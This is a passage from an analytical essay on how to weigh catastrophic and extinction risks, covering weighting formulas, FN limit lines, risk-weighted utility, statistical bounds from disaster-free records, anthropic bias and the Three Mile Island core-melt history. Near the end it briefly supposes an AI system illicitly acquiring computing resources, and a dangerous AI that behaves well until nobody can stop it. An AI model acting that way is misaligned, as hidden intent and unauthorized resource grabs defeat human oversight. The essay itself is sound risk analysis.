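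One reason to agree with him is that a country that lost two-thirds of its people might stop functioning, and the survivors would suffer as a result. But an analyst could count that suffering as a separate harm without giving the deaths extra weight. This reason also doesn't apply to extinction, which leaves no survivors.

The power method also makes the value of saving a person depend on how many other people die in the same event. With γ = 2, rescuing one person from an accident that would otherwise kill 100 prevents 199 units of harm, while rescuing the only victim of an accident prevents one.

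Analysts must also decide what counts as one event. Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, contrasts a train accident at Kaprun in Austria, which killed 155 people and led to two days of national mourning, with a year in which 552 people died on Austrian roads, which few people would call a catastrophe. Yet if a government raised the speed limit and caused 155 extra road deaths in four months, he thinks we might well call the result a catastrophe. If an analyst treats the 1,000 single deaths as one yearly total and raises that total to the power 1.2, the extinction risk gets only 24 times as much weight as those deaths, instead of 96 times. An AI system that gave the same fatal medical advice in thousands of towns would raise the same problem.

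The American judge Richard Posner used a cruder method, a flat multiplier on the value of each life. In 2004 he estimated the benefit of preventing human extinction in 2100 by valuing each of 12 billion lives at $28 million, or $336 quadrillion in total. He chose the high value per life to reflect the horror of extinction. It is about three and a half times the $8 million that the US Environmental Protection Agency was using when Rheinberger and Treich wrote. A flat multiplier is easier to understand than a power, but its size is just as much a matter of judgment.

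### What people choose when the expected deaths are equal

Anyone who uses a power above 1 is catastrophe averse, meaning that between options with equal expected deaths, they prefer the one less likely to kill many people at once. Rheinberger and Treich define this with a mean-preserving spread, which moves probability from middling death tolls towards both extremes while keeping the average the same. The new distribution is more catastrophic, and a catastrophe-averse person prefers the old one.

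For example, the US president and vice president do not fly together. If every flight had a 1% chance of crashing, flying together would give a 1% chance of losing both. Flying separately would give a 1.98% chance of losing exactly one and a 0.01% chance of losing both. The expected deaths are 0.02 either way, but flying separately makes losing both much less likely. The economist Thomas Schelling gave an example in which he thought people should fly together. A family of four has to fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which has a fatal defect, but nobody knows which. If each person takes a different aircraft, exactly one will die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a 25% chance that all four will die and a 75% chance that nobody will.

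To find out whether people prefer or avoid catastrophic risks when choosing for others, Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies of life-and-death choices published between 1981 and 2012. Thirteen showed a preference for the more catastrophic option, three showed an aversion to it, and three were mixed. In one experiment by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, at least 70% of participants preferred risking a large loss of life to accepting a smaller but certain one. In a survey of 222 people about the London Underground, 67% thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in a single accident, and 20% thought the single accident was worse.

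Wording can reverse such results. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One program would save exactly 200 of them, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain program was chosen by 72% of people when the description gave the number who would be saved, but by only 22% when it gave the number who would die. In a later study by the political scientist James Druckman, the description gave both numbers, and 43% chose the certain program.

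The choices were also hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 people. Rheinberger estimated a power of 0.84 from choices about road accidents with one to six deaths a year. With that power, the 1-in-8.2-million extinction risk would be only a thirty-ninth as bad as the 1,000 single deaths. That conclusion extrapolates from six deaths to 8.2 billion, and nobody in the study endorsed it. Some of the preference for one catastrophe over the same number of separate deaths may also come from numbness to large numbers. If people feel that 1,000 deaths are less than ten times as bad as 100, that feeling is a poor guide to policy.

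Still, the surveys count against the claim that society as a whole wants regulators to give large accidents more weight. Officials and safety professionals may favor the extra weight more than the public does. In one of the three studies that found catastrophe aversion, 22 senior French administrators were strongly averse, though Rheinberger and Treich caution that people responsible for local safety may have had other constraints in mind.

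More evidence of this kind comes from France's nuclear safety institute, IRSN. Momal (2014), in *Estimating Farmer’s risk aversion*, surveyed colleagues there using a formula that he derived from the work of F. R. Farmer, an early analyst of reactor safety. In 1967 Farmer had drawn a graph for choosing reactor sites, on which a tenfold increase in the radioactive release had to come with more than a tenfold cut in probability. Momal wrote the value of a risk as

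V = p^(1 − a) × x,

where p is the probability, x is the loss and a measures risk aversion. When a is 0, V is the expected loss. Farmer's graph implied a value of about 0.33, which makes an accident with a one-in-a-million probability count for 100 times its expected loss. The 1-in-8.2-million extinction risk would count for about 190 times its expected deaths.

Momal asked his colleagues what number they would have to divide an accident's probability by to divide its risk by 2, 3, 5 and 10. Someone who answers "2" to the first question is risk neutral (a = 0), while someone who answers "4" has an a of 0.5. He received 37 responses about a severe accident with controlled releases and a major one with releases comparable to Fukushima's. Eleven people gave risk-neutral answers for both accidents, and eight more did so only for the severe one. Among those who were not risk neutral, the average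 a was 0.4 to 0.45 for the severe accident and above 0.6 for the major one.

Most of these professionals were therefore risk averse, and more so for the larger accident, as Farmer would have expected. But they found the questions extremely hard, and many felt they were taking a test with a right answer. Some simply squared each number or multiplied it by ten. Momal varied only the probability and never asked anyone to choose between one large accident and many small ones. His results are better evidence about how nuclear professionals use the word "risk" than about which accidents they would prevent first.

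### Catastrophe avoidance and fairness

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in 1980 that avoiding catastrophes can conflict with treating people fairly. Stefánsson illustrates the conflict with Ann and Bob, the only two doctors in a remote village. Under one option, Ann is certain to die and Bob is safe. Under the other, each has an independent 50% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases. Sharing the risk is fairer, but it brings a 25% chance that both will die, leaving the village without a doctor.

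When deaths are independent, making people's risks more equal without changing the expected number of deaths always makes very high and very low death tolls more likely. The variance of the death toll is the sum of p(1 − p) over everyone at risk, where p is each person's chance of dying. For a fixed number of expected deaths, that sum is largest when everyone has the same p.

Fairness probably explains some of the apparent preference for catastrophic risks in the surveys. In one study by Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin, 100 islanders faced a fatal disease and there was not enough serum to protect them fully. A public health officer could give everyone a low dose, leaving each person with a 10% chance of dying, or give it all to the 50 northerners, leaving them with a 5% chance and the southerners with 15%. Both plans had ten expected deaths, and 52 of the 53 participants chose equal doses.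 Rheinberger and Treich count this as evidence against catastrophe aversion, since equal doses are the more catastrophic plan. But the variance of the death toll is 9 with equal doses and 8.75 with unequal ones. Hardly anyone would notice that difference, so the participants almost certainly chose equal doses to be fair to the southerners.

Keeney's result depends on people dying independently of one another. In *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) point out that this limits its relevance to real catastrophes, where one event kills many people. They work out when the conflict persists among correlated risks, and find that it does not always do so. Suppose there is a 40% chance that Ann and Bob both die, a 20% chance that only Ann dies and a 40% chance that both live. Ann's risk is 60% and Bob's is 40%. Replacing this with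 a coin toss in which exactly one of them dies would make their risks equal and ensure that the village keeps a doctor.

In an extinction, everyone dies together, so the deaths are completely correlated. Everyone also faces the same chance of dying, so reducing that chance benefits everyone equally and Keeney's conflict does not arise. The conflict returns when a government has to choose between reducing the extinction risk and preventing the 1,000 single deaths. If those deaths all occur among construction workers, fairness is a reason to help the workers first. People who care about equal outcomes have a further reason to help them first, because extinction leaves nobody better off than anybody else. Rheinberger and Treich show that some social welfare formulas that penalize unequal outcomes favor shared disasters for this reason. When the shared disaster is extinction, that preference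 seems a good reason to doubt that equality of outcomes should settle the question.

### Limit lines for large accidents

Some regulators, instead of calculating a weighted total, draw a limit line on an FN curve, the graph of the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. If F(N) is that frequency, the rule is

F(N) ≤ C / N^a.

C is the highest frequency allowed for accidents with at least one death, and a sets how steeply the limit falls as accidents get larger (this a is unrelated to Momal's). TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, another chapter of the Dutch engineering textbook, calls the line risk neutral when a is 1 and risk averse when a is 2. With a = 2, accidents that kill ten times as many people have to be 100 times rarer.

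The Dutch criterion for hazardous industrial sites uses C = 0.001 and a = 2. It allows a chemical plant to have an accident that kills ten or more people at most once in 100,000 years, and one that kills 1,000 or more at most once in a billion years. For 8.2 billion deaths, the limit is about 1.5 in 10²³ a year, and no evidence could show that a real technology was that safe.

The criterion was meant for single facilities such as chemical plants and fuel stations, not for human extinction. Even for those facilities, the authorities may allow a plant to exceed the line if they give reasons. TU Delft shows that C = 0.001 can come from dividing a national allowance among 1,000 independent sites. For a single site, the same calculation would give C = 1, and the limit for extinction would be a thousand times looser, though still only about 1.5 in 10²⁰.

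The national allowance uses another weighting, which a Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed. It adds three standard deviations of the yearly death toll to the expected deaths. For 1,000 independent single deaths a year, the standard deviation is about 32, so the total is about 1,100. For the 1-in-8.2-million extinction risk, the standard deviation is about 2.9 million, so the total is about 8.6 million. The extinction risk gets nearly 8,000 times as much weight as the single deaths.

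*What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997), the best-known criticism of limit lines, argues that they lead to inconsistent and sometimes unreasonable judgments. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) restates the argument with two engineering systems and the line 1/N. One system has 0.1 accidents a year, each killing ten people. The other has 0.01 accidents a year, each killing 100. Both systems exactly touch the line, so each is only just tolerable. A regulator who considers them together should double the allowance to 2/N and find the pair only just tolerable too. But the combined frequency of accidents with ten or more deaths is 0.11 a year against an allowance of 0.2, so the pair uses only 55% of the allowance. If the regulator instead treats the pair as one system and keeps the line 1/N,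 it fails, because 0.11 is more than 0.1.

The verdict on the same accidents therefore depends on how the regulator groups the systems. A regulator who wanted a limit line for AI would have to decide whether to apply it to each model, each company or the whole industry.

Limit lines also ignore most of the FN curve, because a system passes or fails at the single point where its curve comes closest to the line or goes furthest above it. Suppose a system's curve follows the limit line 1/N exactly from one death to 1,000. This system has about 7.5 expected deaths a year, while a system with 0.1 accidents a year and ten deaths in each has one, yet both are "just tolerable".

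Evans and Verlander would replace the limit lines with a limit on expected disutility, meaning the average harm after any weighting. This removes the inconsistency because averages add up. If two systems each reach their limit, their combined expected disutility is exactly the sum of the two limits. A regulator who accepts this criticism and gives up limit lines can still give catastrophes extra weight by using a power above 1 when measuring the harm.

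### Changing the weight of probabilities

A person can also change how much the probabilities count, instead of adjusting the number of deaths. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) separates these two kinds of risk aversion. Someone who maximizes expected utility can be as cautious as she likes about lives by valuing each additional life saved less or more than the one before, but she still multiplies each outcome's utility by its unadjusted probability.

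Farmer's formula changes the probability, but the change depends on how the analyst describes the accident. She could divide a one-in-a-million accident into ten scenarios, each with the same death toll and a probability of one in ten million. With a = 0.33, the ten scenarios together would have more than twice the weight of the original accident, although the danger is the same.

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory without this defect, called risk-weighted expected utility. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, sets it out as follows. Rank the possible outcomes from worst to best. Then choose a function r that turns probabilities into weights, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. The weight of an outcome is

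r(probability of doing at least that well) − r(probability of doing better).

An option's value is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its weight. If r(p) = p, this sum is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², bad outcomes get more weight and good ones get less.

Pettigrew's example is a birdwatcher named Sheila, who enjoys every new species equally. One nature reserve will certainly show her 49 new species. Another will show her 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has, and she thinks the two are equally likely. The second reserve has the higher expected value, 50 species against 49. But with r(p) = p², the chance of seeing 100 has a weight of only 0.25, so the second reserve is worth 25 species and she chooses the first.

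If a catastrophe has a probability of 1%, the chance of doing better is 0.99, so the catastrophe's weight is 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, roughly double its probability. For rarer catastrophes the factor is even closer to two, so the 1-in-8.2-million extinction risk is about twice as bad as 1,000 certain deaths. Raising the chance of doing better to the power k, instead of squaring it, multiplies a rare catastrophe's weight by at most k. A factor of 96 would therefore need a k of at least 96, and a person with that k would rather save one life for certain than take a coin toss between saving a billion lives and saving none. Risk-weighted utility therefore gives catastrophes only modest extra weight, unless a person is also absurdly cautious about everything else.

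It can even count against preventing extinction. Pettigrew addresses longtermists, who hold that securing a good long-run future should be among the world's top priorities. He imagines a donor who can support a Happy Future Fund, which lowers the chance of extinction in the next century by 1 in 100,000, or a Quiet End Foundation, which raises it by the same amount. He considers four futures:

| Future | Value | Probability if the donor does nothing |
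|---|---|---|
| A billion happy years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| A middling future | 10¹¹ | nearly 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| A billion miserable years | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

If extinction becomes less likely, all the other futures become proportionally more likely. The happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, so the Happy Future Fund raises expected utility by about a billion units, each worth a year of extraordinarily good life.

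Suppose instead that the donor is mildly risk averse, with r(p) = p^1.5. The weight of the happy future falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, while the weight of the miserable one rises from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 6.7 million. The miserable future now has almost five times the weight of the happy one, so the donor should give to the Quiet End Foundation. Pettigrew finds this conclusion alarming. He expects many readers to see it as a reason to reject the moral theory behind it, but he does not take a side.

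Pettigrew also argues that donors who are not risk averse might have to act as if they were. In his example, a climber leading a roped group has to decide, without consulting the others, whether to continue up a dangerous slope. Three of the eight would rather turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, which suggests giving extra weight to the most cautious people a decision affects. A decision about extinction affects everyone, including people not yet born.

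Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, dispute this use of other people's caution. Many people share Pettigrew's intuition about the climber, but Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a duty not to expose others to serious harm without their consent explains it more naturally. They claim only that this duty fits popular intuitions better, not that it exists. The duty also fits a case where Pettigrew's principle has trouble. Most people would see nothing wrong with giving a friend a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash, even if the friend might be cautious.

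They add that the principle fails when a decision changes who will exist. Suppose a woman can have a child in her turbulent twenties or a different child in her settled thirties. The earlier child would have an equal chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. The later child would certainly have a satisfactory life, and would grow up to love risk. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude to risk implies that she should have had the other. *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future* makes the related point that nobody has found an acceptable way to combine people's attitudes to risk when the population depends on the choice.

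Their most practical reply is that a risk-averse donor who fears a miserable future should work to prevent misery, for instance by making permanent dictatorship less likely. Whatever one's attitude to risk, turning a miserable future into a happy or middling one is better than turning it into extinction. Trying to hasten extinction could also backfire, since humanity would hardly agree to it and the remaining methods, such as war, might leave the survivors in misery. This reply seems right about what to do, but it doesn't refute Pettigrew's point. Extinction is not the worst future in his table, so being risk averse is different from wanting to prevent extinction. An analyst who counts only the deaths of people now alive avoids this difficulty, because by that measure nothing is worse than everyone dying.

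### Extinction as a different kind of loss

Many people who give extinction extra weight care less about the number of deaths than about the end of humanity. The philosopher Derek Parfit illustrated this view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second would end human history.

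Counting deaths gives the opposite answer to Parfit's. With 8.2 billion people alive, a war that kills 99% of them causes about 8.1 billion deaths, and a war that kills everyone causes only 82 million more. Supporting his judgment takes a different measure of harm, because raising the number of deaths to a power γ changes little unless γ is extremely large. With γ = 2, the first 99% of deaths still account for 98% of the harm. The last 1% would account for more than half only if γ were about 69 or higher, which would make an accident that kills two people worse than 10²⁰ accidents that each kill one.

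Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, tries to define such a measure. Extinction itself won't quite do, she argues, because humanity will die out eventually whatever happens, and because our descendants might evolve into another species without any disaster. Some disasters would also be about as bad as extinction without killing everyone, such as a worldwide dictatorship that could never be overthrown. She therefore considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. In symbols, an event C qualifies if

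E[V] − E[V | C] > α × (E[V] − E[V | X]),

where V is the value of the future, X is immediate and painless extinction, and α is a large fraction such as 50% or 90%.

Suppose the future is worth 100 units more, on average, than immediate extinction. A war that killed 99% of people but left a 90% chance of full recovery would reduce that value by about 10 units, so it would not qualify. A permanent dictatorship that left only 20 units would qualify if α were 50% but not if it were 90%.

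The formula seems to count the discovery of a catastrophe as an existential catastrophe itself. Greaves gives the example of a dictatorship that is secretly permanent. When people discover that they can never overthrow it, they lower their estimate of the future's value, even though the catastrophe happened earlier, when the dictators took power. Greaves would solve this by considering only what the discovery would cause, not what it would reveal.

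Giving catastrophes more weight than their expected deaths can be consistent with expected value, since counting future people can already make the expected loss enormous. In the model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner gives up a substantial share of consumption even when the extinction risk can never exceed 0.000001, especially if the planner is patient and AI would make the economy grow quickly. But anyone who starts from expected deaths, as a safety regulator would, has to account for the lost future separately.

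How much extra weight to give catastrophes depends on contested values. Greaves acknowledges that some views, including those that give suffering much more weight than happiness, may not treat early extinction as enormously bad. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that definitions based on lost value build one group's ideals into the study of risk. Under an early and influential definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a billion years of sustainable and equal life without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would agree. They would study the probability of extinction separately from why extinction is bad. That would help with the probability, but anyone ranking extinction against other dangers would still need to work out why it is bad.

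Surveys suggest that the public's view is closer to counting deaths than to Parfit's view. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 2,507 people in Britain and the United States about extinction and about disasters from which humanity could recover. Participants thought extinction should be prevented but did not find it uniquely bad, though more of them did when asked about the extinction of an animal species. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* reports that 69% of Americans in one sample and 70% of Chinese participants said extinction within the next 100 years would be bad. Most of the rest called it neither good nor bad.

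On a stricter view, no ordinary benefit could justify any increase in extinction risk. Stefánsson presents the case against this view, based on expected utility theory, which implies that some increase is small enough to accept for a 0.1% rise in world output. That may sound shocking, but people accept a small extra chance of death for a small reward when they cross a road to pick up a $10 bill.

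A milder version sets a threshold and treats every outcome worse than it as a catastrophe, as some AI laws do with a fixed number of deaths or amount of damage. The philosopher Martin Peterson proved that aversion to catastrophes defined this way violates principles of rational choice that are weaker than those of expected utility theory. A threshold also treats very similar outcomes differently, since with a threshold of 1,000 deaths, one more death can turn an ordinary accident into a catastrophe.

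### Planning for the worst case

Maximin, the most cautious rule, ignores probabilities. A person following it picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Stefánsson considers it for cases where people know a catastrophe is possible but cannot say how likely it is, or even whether it is more likely than some other event. He includes extinction by AI among these cases because he regards experts' probabilities for it as guesses.

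Maximin forbids too much. If building a new AI system could cause extinction and the worst result of not building it is slower medical progress, the rule forbids building it, even if the chance of extinction is one in a trillion and the system would cure every cancer. In practice, the rule may not give an answer. Without the AI system, humanity might die out in a pandemic that the system would have stopped, so the worst outcome is extinction either way.

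Precautionary principles are meant to keep some of this caution without its absurdities. Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the principle are paralyzing because regulation and inaction both carry risks, so the principle would forbid both. He still favors special precautions against catastrophes, provided that governments also consider what the precautions cost.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner accepts maximin only under conditions that John Rawls set out. The rule applies when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and would face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. Gardiner adds that the feared outcomes must be realistic. Extinction by AI arguably meets the conditions about probabilities and unacceptable outcomes. The condition about gains is harder to meet if AI could prevent millions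 of deaths from disease.

Daniel Steel, another philosopher, requires precautions to be proportionate. A precaution must not create a danger that the same principle would forbid, and if several precautions would work, people should choose the one with the fewest side effects. This rules out a ban on AI research if the ban would create a realistic risk of catastrophe. But it is hard to judge which risks are realistic without at least a rough idea of their probabilities.

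Economists have a compromise for people who have only a rough idea of a probability. An analyst lists all the probabilities she considers reasonable, calculates each option's expected utility under each of them, and chooses the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. Suppose she thinks the chance of extinction by AI this century is between 0.1% and 5%. In judging whether to build the technology, she acts as if it were 5%, which means 410 million expected deaths, compared with 8.2 million at 0.1%. Stefánsson notes that even this rule is arguably too cautious, and that the analyst could also give some weight to the optimistic end. With equal weights she would act on 2.55%, or about 209 million expected deaths.

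If she widens the range to 0% to 100%, the rule turns back into maximin. She no longer has to settle on one probability, but she has to justify both ends of the range.

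## What a record without disasters can show

Past experience could help justify the top of that range if it ruled out high probabilities. AI has not yet caused human extinction, and statisticians have standard methods for calculating an upper limit on the yearly probability of an event from a run of years without one.

### Ten safe years

Suppose that a disaster has the same probability p every year and that one year's outcome does not affect the next. The chance of n safe years in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 50%, ten safe years would be a one-in-a-thousand fluke, so an analyst who had seen ten could dismiss that value. If p were 1%, ten safe years would occur 90% of the time, so she could not. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. They find the value of p at which the safe run would have had only a 5% chance and call it the 95% upper bound:

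(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Ten years without a disaster give an upper bound of about 26% on the annual probability of one. A higher probability would make that record surprising, but the record is compatible with any lower one.

For longer records, p is about 3/n, a shortcut known as the "rule of three". Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For a hundred safe years the rule gives 3%, against an exact figure of 2.95%. For ten years it gives 30%, which is a little too high because p is no longer small.

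An upper bound is not a best guess. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace supplied one with his rule of succession. He assumed that, before any observations, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Each safe year then shifts weight towards the lower values. After s disasters in n years, the probability of a disaster next year is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

After ten years without a disaster, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/12, or 8.3%, chance of one in the next year. Much of that figure comes from Laplace's starting assumption, which implies a chance of 1/2 before the first year. Few people would say that an untried technology has an even chance of killing everyone within a year, and an analyst who starts with a lower probability will get a lower figure after the same ten years.

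Ten years are also far too few to settle the disagreements that matter. Someone who believes there is a 10% chance of extinction within ten years would give ten safe years a 90% chance, while someone who puts the risk at one in a million a year would consider them nearly certain. An onlooker who found the two equally credible beforehand should, after a safe decade, favor the second only slightly, by about 53% to 47%. Lowering the upper bound to 1 in 10,000 a year, or roughly 1% a century, would take 30,000 safe years.

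Nuclear engineers have a similar problem, even though they can pool the experience of hundreds of reactors. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, calculated that if core damage occurred once per 100,000 reactor-years, there would be an 86% chance of seeing none in the world's 15,000 reactor-years. Core damage has in fact occurred, but even if it had not, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 1 in 5,000 reactor-years, twenty times the assumed rate.

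### Safe years that fit both models

Both formulas treat the ten years as ten identical trials, but the AI systems that people fear most are more capable than any in use during those years. If only systems beyond some level of ability could cause extinction, and nobody has built one yet, then n is zero. We then can't rule out any value of p, and Laplace's rule gives its starting value of 1/2. If only the systems of the past two years were capable enough, n is 2 and the upper bound is 78%.

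*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, turns this into a general argument. The essay calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks would reach roughly the same figure from the available evidence. The chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact is canonical because astronomers keep collecting data that bear directly on it, so people who start with very different estimates will end up with similar ones.

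The essay contrasts this with two models of AI, one in which things go well and one in which they end in catastrophe. By Bayes' theorem,

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if catastrophe is coming ÷ probability of the evidence if it is not).

Both models predict that the years before any catastrophe will be safe. The ratio of the probabilities they give a safe year is therefore about 1, so another safe year barely changes the odds between them.

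Averaging over many models may not bring people into agreement because, according to the essay, they also disagree about which families of models are simple enough to take seriously. Suppose one family puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% and another puts it at 2%. An analyst who gives the first family nine-tenths of the weight gets 81%, while one who gives it one-tenth gets 11%. If both families fit the safe years equally well, the two analysts will stay that far apart.

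Evidence from a major event might not settle the disagreement either. If a new AI system finds a large number of unknown security flaws, one camp may conclude that AI abilities are growing faster than people's ability to control them, while another may lower its estimate of the risk because it expects the shock to bring regulation in time.

The argument is sound for some pairs of models, but the essay goes too far in claiming that even a thousand safe years would not outweigh the priors. Someone who believes the risk is a constant 1 in 95 a year would put the chance of a thousand safe years at about 1 in 40,000, and should abandon that belief long before the thousand years are over. The claim holds only for a pessimist who thinks all the danger lies beyond a threshold that nobody has crossed and who doesn't predict when anyone will cross it.

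Models can also make different predictions about what happens before a catastrophe. Suppose a pessimistic model predicts two serious warning incidents a year and an optimistic model predicts one every five years. If the incidents are independent, a year with none favors the optimistic model by 6 to 1, and a year with three favors the pessimistic model by 165 to 1. A few years of such evidence would outweigh most people's starting odds.

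The essay accepts this exception and recommends using it. Rival camps would have to agree in advance on an observable event that must come before a catastrophe, such as an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million worth of computing resources, and on whether seeing it should raise or lower their estimates. The method does not work for a pessimist who expects a dangerous system to behave well until nobody can stop it. She expects no warnings, so a year without any is not evidence against her view.

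### Whether survival biases the record

Another reason to distrust a record without extinctions is that nobody could have observed any other kind. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) gave that name to the histories that are hidden because they left no observers, and argued that these histories make people underestimate the most destructive hazards. ("Anthropic" here means relating to the existence of observers, not the AI company.)

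In their simplest model, a giant volcanic eruption occurs in a given period with probability P, and humanity survives an eruption with probability Q. Let P be 0.5 and Q be 0.1, and imagine 100 planets. Fifty have no eruption. Fifty have one, and people survive on five of those. Inhabitants remain on 55 planets, and only 5 of the 55, or 1 in 11, find an eruption in their past. The true probability is 5.5 times that. In general, the ratio is

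(1 − P + PQ) / Q,

which grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that people should have "no confidence" in estimates from history for events that would certainly kill everyone.

They applied this to the debate over particle colliders. Physicists had found it reassuring that cosmic rays, some with far more energy than any collider could produce, had been hitting the Earth and the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying them. But if a collision had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to observe it. Max Tegmark and Bostrom had avoided this problem by considering when the Earth formed. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster struck. The Earth formed rather late, which suggests that the rate of such disasters is below one in a billion a year.

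Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this detour is unnecessary. The factor of 5.5 describes what survivors will see if the true probability is one-half, but survivors need to infer the true probability from what they see. In doing so, they must also consider that a very dangerous planet would probably not have lasted.

Suppose eleven periods pass on a million dangerous planets, where P is 1/2, and a million milder ones, where P is 1/11, with Q still 0.1. People will survive to find exactly one past eruption on about 540 of the dangerous planets and about 39,000 of the milder ones. The record is therefore a fair guide to which kind of planet a survivor lives on, and anyone who finds one eruption in it should bet about 70 to 1 that her planet is one of the milder ones.

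Thomas supports this with the example of a Martian who watches the Earth from a safe distance. She could have seen humanity die out, so she should treat its long survival as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. A human who knows the same facts about the Earth has the same evidence and should come to the same conclusion. Thomas acknowledges that his analysis depends on how people should reason from the fact that they exist, which is disputed. Still, he seems right in his central point that anyone who corrects for the histories that no one survived to observe must also count survival itself as evidence.

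This dispute matters less for AI than one might expect. If Ćirković and colleagues are right, ten safe years are no evidence about the probability of extinction, whereas Thomas's view implies that it is probably below 26% a year, provided those years tested the right systems. On either view, the absence of an AI disaster that killed a million people counts fully as evidence of how likely such disasters are, because one would have left plenty of witnesses.

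### "No core melt yet"

Observers can also be wrong about whether the record is clean. In *Bayesian Estimation of Core-Melt Probability* (January 1984), the physicist Lewis applied Bayes' theorem to the probability of a core melt in a commercial reactor. He based his starting probabilities on the official Reactor Safety Study and added one observation, that no core had melted yet. This lowered the average probability by a factor of 2 to 4. Lewis wrote that he wanted to illustrate the procedure, "not to argue for the decrease".

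An invented example shows how a clean record can have such a large effect. Suppose an analyst thinks that a type of reactor melts down either once in 500 reactor-years or once in 50,000, and considers the two rates equally likely. Her average estimate is about 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year. After a thousand reactor-years without a meltdown, the higher rate has only a 12% chance of being correct, and her average falls to about 1 in 3,800. If one accident in that period was in fact a meltdown but had been misclassified, the higher rate has a 93% chance of being correct, and her average should be about 1 in 540, roughly seven times as high.

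Lewis's observation turned out to depend on such a classification. On March 28, 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and overheated. According to the history *Three Mile Island* (2019), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimated within days that the accident had damaged 2 to 15% of the core and that any melting of fuel was "insignificant". Later analyses pointed to worse damage, but nobody could look inside the reactor for more than three years.

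In the summer of 1982, engineers lowered a camera into the core. They found a large void and a heap of rubble where the tops of the fuel assemblies had been. The company in charge of the cleanup said it was encouraged because the fuel seemed to have shattered without melting. That was still the public position when Lewis published his note.

In February 1985, after inspecting more of the core and analyzing debris, investigators had strong evidence that fuel had melted. The Los Angeles Times' *70% of TMI Core Melted in Accident, Scientist Estimates* described this as the first public disclosure of melted uranium fuel. The disclosure came almost six years after the accident and 13 months after Lewis's note. The estimates then kept rising. Rempe, Farmer and colleagues (2012) report the eventual finding that at least 45% of the core had melted and nearly 19 tonnes of material had moved to the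 bottom of the reactor vessel.

*Core-Melt Probability Update* (Lewis, 1988) returned to the subject with a narrower definition of a core melt, "core on the floor". By that definition the American record still had no core melts, because the vessel at Three Mile Island had held. The definition is reasonable, since molten fuel is much more dangerous if it escapes the vessel. But if analysts narrow the definition after each accident, the record can stay free of core melts indefinitely, so they need to settle on a definition before they count.

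The survival of the reactor vessel at Three Mile Island also surprised the experts. The first molten material to reach the bottom met a small amount of water and hardened into a crust, which nobody had predicted, and the crust protected the steel from what followed. A five-year international project found that the vessel was stronger than experts had believed, but could not establish how close it had come to failing. Recording only that the core stayed in the vessel leaves out most of what the accident revealed.

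### Counting near misses

A record without disasters can still provide information about risk if it includes precursors, which are events that stopped short of disaster but would have become disasters if more safeguards had failed. Precursors are more common than disasters, so analysts can often count them even when no disasters have occurred.

Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979), in *Expert Opinion and Statistical Evidence*, estimated the frequency of core melts from operating experience that included near misses. They then adjusted the estimate with the Reactor Safety Study's figure, which they treated as the opinion of one expert who might be wrong. Martz (1979), in *On the Correct Use of the Bayesian Method*, objected that analysts should start with opinion and update it with data. Apostolakis and Mosleh replied that new evidence about events this rare will almost always come as expert opinion,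 and that treating Three Mile Island as just another statistical point would be inappropriate.

Lewis (1984), in *Precursors in Bayesian Estimation of Core-Melt Probability*, split the probability of a core melt into two factors, the probability of a precursor and the probability that the rest of the system then fails. If a precursor occurs once in 100 reactor-years and the remaining safeguards fail one time in 50, a core melts on average once in 5,000 reactor-years. Experience can correct the estimate of the first factor long before the first melt.

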